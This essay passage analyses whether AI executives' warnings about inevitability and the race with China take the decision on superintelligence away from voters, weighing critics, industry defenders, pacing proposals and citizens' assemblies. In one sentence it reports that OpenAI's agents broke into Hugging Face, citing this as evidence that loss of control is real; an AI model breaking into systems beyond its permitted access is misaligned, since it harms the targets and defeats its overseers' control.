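Barkett found that Altman's and Amodei's essays make their companies seem necessary. O'Sullivan describes a similar pattern, in which company heads warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". His main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, the directors who had opposed Altman resigned, and he returned. The episode is good evidence that an internal check can fail when a company's staff and funders oppose it. But it was Altman's employees and his largest funder who found him indispensable, so we learn little about the public from it.

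In a January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say, Axios reported. Quartz interpreted the essay as an attempt to position Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly. It could easily have been both a sincere warning and good publicity.

In September a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments", then explained that he meant oversight or joint governance, which would be "the work of years". Lovely concludes that Amodei would never accept a position fully subordinate to any government. That goes further than the evidence, since Amodei has asked Congress to let regulators block the training of dangerous models. Lovely's point about timing is stronger. Amodei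 has written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027, so joint governance that takes years to set up might come too late to affect whether anyone builds it.

The companies hold this power mainly because a business can train any model that the law doesn't forbid. They would hold it even if their leaders had never made these claims. The claims matter more if they persuade officials to leave the law as it is.

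### Do officials act on the claims whatever voters think?

The evidence that these claims take the decision away from the public is strongest for the race with China. Majorities preferred caution in polls from 2025 and 2026, while the federal government mostly promoted speed and gave the race as its reason. The administration's AI Action Plan opened with the race, and Senator Cruz and Treasury Secretary Bessent cited foreign competition when they argued against regulation or international standards.

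The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands", as though the race had its own momentum. It described the US government as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. Savage Minds' *Tenants in a Digital Domain* blames the lack of legislation on lawmakers' fear of losing ground to China, though lawmakers' real motives are hard to establish.

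Responding to Amodei's September essay, Trump refused to slow down because he wanted to win the race, Alberto reports, even though the heads of four leading companies had backed a slower pace. Some of these companies had spent years telling Washington about the race and could not easily take the argument back. Trump may also have his own reasons for believing it, in which case an elected president was making the decision, against the companies' advice and the preference that most voters express.

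But policy has not always favoured speed. The Trump administration suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks, Congress did not enact the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and New York and Colorado passed AI laws of their own. Many voters want slower AI, but most also want the United States to lead in it, so an official who favours speed can claim to be serving one of their preferences. Many of those who want slower AI vote mainly on prices or war, so politicians can ignore them on AI without losing their seats.

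Officials could have favoured speed without hearing any of the industry's claims, because they receive campaign money, want economic growth before the next election and may distrust regulation in general. Oldenburg and Papyshev found deterministic ideas about AI in the policies of several governments, but they say it is unclear whether these ideas reach governments through lobbying, the media or some other channel. They suggest interviewing the people involved.

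Comparing the states with Congress is a rough test of whether the China argument influences legislators. State legislators aren't responsible for national defence, so the race with China should matter less to them, and some states have passed safety laws that Congress has not. But a single party controls many state legislatures, and state bills rarely need the equivalent of 60 votes in the Senate, so the difference could have other causes. Records of private briefings would be better evidence. One already on record suggests the argument didn't persuade, since the intelligence official who heard Altman's warning about China in 2017 decided that it was a sales pitch.

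Officials repeat the claims and often act as if they were true, while most voters say they want more caution. Nobody has shown that officials would have acted differently without the claims.

### Critics who reject the idea of superintelligence

AI Now and O'Sullivan think that the idea of superintelligence itself gives companies power. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so grand and vague that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people are not set up to solve climate change together and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into a programme to advance AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field, and AI Now says the programme failed even by its own standards.

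O'Sullivan notes that researchers have predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century. He argues that such dates are close enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to postpone accountability. Meanwhile, he says, people neglect existing harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers' movements.

These critics think that warnings of doom reinforce the same story. AI Now argues that such warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage an arms race to keep those systems from China. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that stories of catastrophe are already creating "political lock-in effects", and mention that Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023.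 Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism even among critics of the industry. In their reading, the DAIR research institute defends the right not to build a technology, but also suggests that AI will inevitably deepen inequality unless there is radical change.

Showing who gains from talk of superintelligence does not show that superintelligence is impossible. AI Now cited a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but the survey dates from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. O'Sullivan wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that made losing control of AI look much less hypothetical.

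The industry's behaviour does not fit this critique well either. Bareis and colleagues describe California's SB 1047 as a bill framed by an alarmist story about existential risk. The bill would have made companies legally liable, and many of them lobbied against it. If warnings of catastrophe mainly helped the industry, it would have had less reason to fight the bill. The complaint that these warnings distract the public from nearer harms is also doubtful. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk did not consistently make people less worried about those harms.

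### Critics who want a prohibition

Other critics believe that superintelligence is possible and want governments to forbid it. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) argues that the public has some leverage because large models require specialised chips in data centres, which need land, permits, grid connections, electricity and water. It calls for a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards, though it accepts that AI has benefits in medicine and education. According to Common Dreams, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to go further by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

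thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and accuses Amodei of narrowing the range of possible responses. Amodei had called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", yet he argued in the same essay that others will build powerful AI regardless. If believing in inevitable doom can help bring it about, believing in inevitable AI can do the same.

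Voters have already refused AI projects locally, rejecting data centres in almost every ballot measure on the subject in November 2026. They knew they could refuse, and a vote on a local project can stop it. But a developer can look for a site in the next county, and companies can train models in the data centres they already have. Refusing superintelligence would require a decision that covered every possible site, which is why Senator Sanders wants a treaty.

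The two groups of critics disagree about how to treat superintelligence. If AI Now is right, a treaty against it could make the industry's sales pitch more credible, but if the prohibitionists are right, dismissing it as a sales pitch leaves nobody guarding against it. The groups could still agree on some policies. The Progressive's writers worry about surveillance and workers as well as superintelligence, and limits on data centres would address some of both groups' concerns.

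### The case for the industry's messages

Townhall argues that the public should not vote on new technology. The American founders distrusted direct democracy and created representatives to filter it, and a fearful public that voted on every advance would probably halt progress. On this view, the market is already a form of democracy because customers decide which inventions succeed.

Sales show that people want chatbots, but not that they want superintelligence, because someone can use Claude at work every day and still support a ban on superintelligence. Markets work best when people who dislike a product can avoid it, and even people who never buy an AI product would have to live with superintelligence if somebody built it.

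The point about representatives is stronger. Congress can ban, license or permit superintelligence, and an executive's essay doesn't change that. But companies can keep building until Congress acts, so delay favours them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. If he is right about how fast AI is advancing, Congress could lose its chance to refuse superintelligence before it has properly considered it.

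Executives can also say that a sincere forecast is not coercion. That is true of a forecaster who has no part in building the technology, but the head of a frontier AI company is helping to make the forecast come true. Similarly, a property developer who predicts that houses will cover a field is partly announcing his plans. He may be sincere, but his neighbours should know that he could decide not to build.

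Warnings about China can help the public decide. If Chinese companies were close to superintelligence, voters would need to know. But the warnings have to be accurate, and many Americans wrongly believe that China is already ahead.

Opposition has also grown despite the industry's messages. The *Statement on Superintelligence* gained tens of thousands of signatures, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked governments to help control the pace, and a bill to ban superintelligence reached Congress. Opinion on whether AI is moving too fast hardly changed during 2026, so much of the growth was probably in how organised the opposition was. This growth is good evidence that the messages haven't made people give up, but it doesn't answer the complaint about officials, who can ignore even a large opposition.

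Some defenders of the AI industry distrust Amodei's warnings. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that Americans should remain free to build, and that international limits could let foreign governments restrict what AI systems may write. It cites OpenAI's decision in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, to withhold the full version of GPT-2 over fears of fake news and spam that now look excessive. False alarms like this can also take options away from the public. But GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so overestimating its dangers is weak evidence that warnings about systems that can break into companies are excessive too.

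### Does pacing give the decision back?

Amodei wrote that slower progress would give society more time for public deliberation, which is a gain if people use the time. But he also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he wanted companies to slow down without losing commercial advantage or America's lead. The companies would still be working towards the same goal while the public deliberated.

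Karpf argues that outside evaluators would not give the public much control. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. In his view, evaluators who earn similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic will not be independent, and those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

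Amodei's November proposals answer part of this objection. If Congress gave regulators the power to block training, elected officials could stop a particular model against the company's wishes. But they would be judging whether the model was safe enough, not whether the public wanted superintelligence. Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that AI companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". He evidently thinks people could refuse that step, but he did not say who should decide.

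Other offers of public input give people no way to refuse. Anthropic once worked with a nonprofit to ask about 1,000 Americans which values should guide Claude, but Lovely objects that the company could ignore their answers. Tech Policy Press carried a proposal for a council that would include 100 representative citizens. They would spend three months learning about AI, then help select three "constitutions" for AI models from a pool that included the frontier developers' own. The council would not decide whether anyone should build the models.

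In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of companies and governments. They treat the race as an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies, using risk thresholds the companies set, could reassure a rival government. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, in Noema, proposes a more ambitious plan that adds local referendums, but warns that there may be no time for it.

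An assembly could consider the question that the companies leave out, but it could not enforce its answer. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion mattered because a referendum followed in 2018 and changed the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but ministers weakened many of them. An assembly on superintelligence would have only moral authority unless governments committed beforehand to follow its proposals or put them to a binding vote. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to do this, and the American government only slightly less so.

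Pacing could therefore give elected governments more control over speed and safety if Congress passes the laws Amodei wants. But the companies would still decide whether to build superintelligence unless a government took that decision from them.

### What would a message that respects choice contain?

A company can argue for superintelligence and still leave people a real choice. It would have to separate what it expects from what it intends, and admit that others could stop it. An honest version might read like this:

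"We are trying to build superintelligence, and we think there is an even chance that we or a competitor will succeed by 2032. Governments could delay this by limiting chips, and could perhaps prevent it through an agreement that included China. We oppose both, for the reasons below. If the law forbids building it, we will stop."

The reasons should include figures that readers can check. A company that warns about China should give the size of the American lead and estimate how much a particular rule would reduce it. A company that promises cures should say which diseases it means, when patients might get the treatments, and how much of the work narrower AI could do. Companies should also disclose what they stand to earn, and anyone they pay to spread the message should name them as the sponsor.

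Opponents should be just as candid with the public. People who want a ban should concede that it may delay some cures, and explain what they would do if China refused to join. People who call superintelligence a fantasy should say what evidence would change their minds.

The hardest promise for companies to make will probably be to stop if the public says no. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But people might refuse for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs or a wish to live without it, and OpenAI's statement does not cover those.
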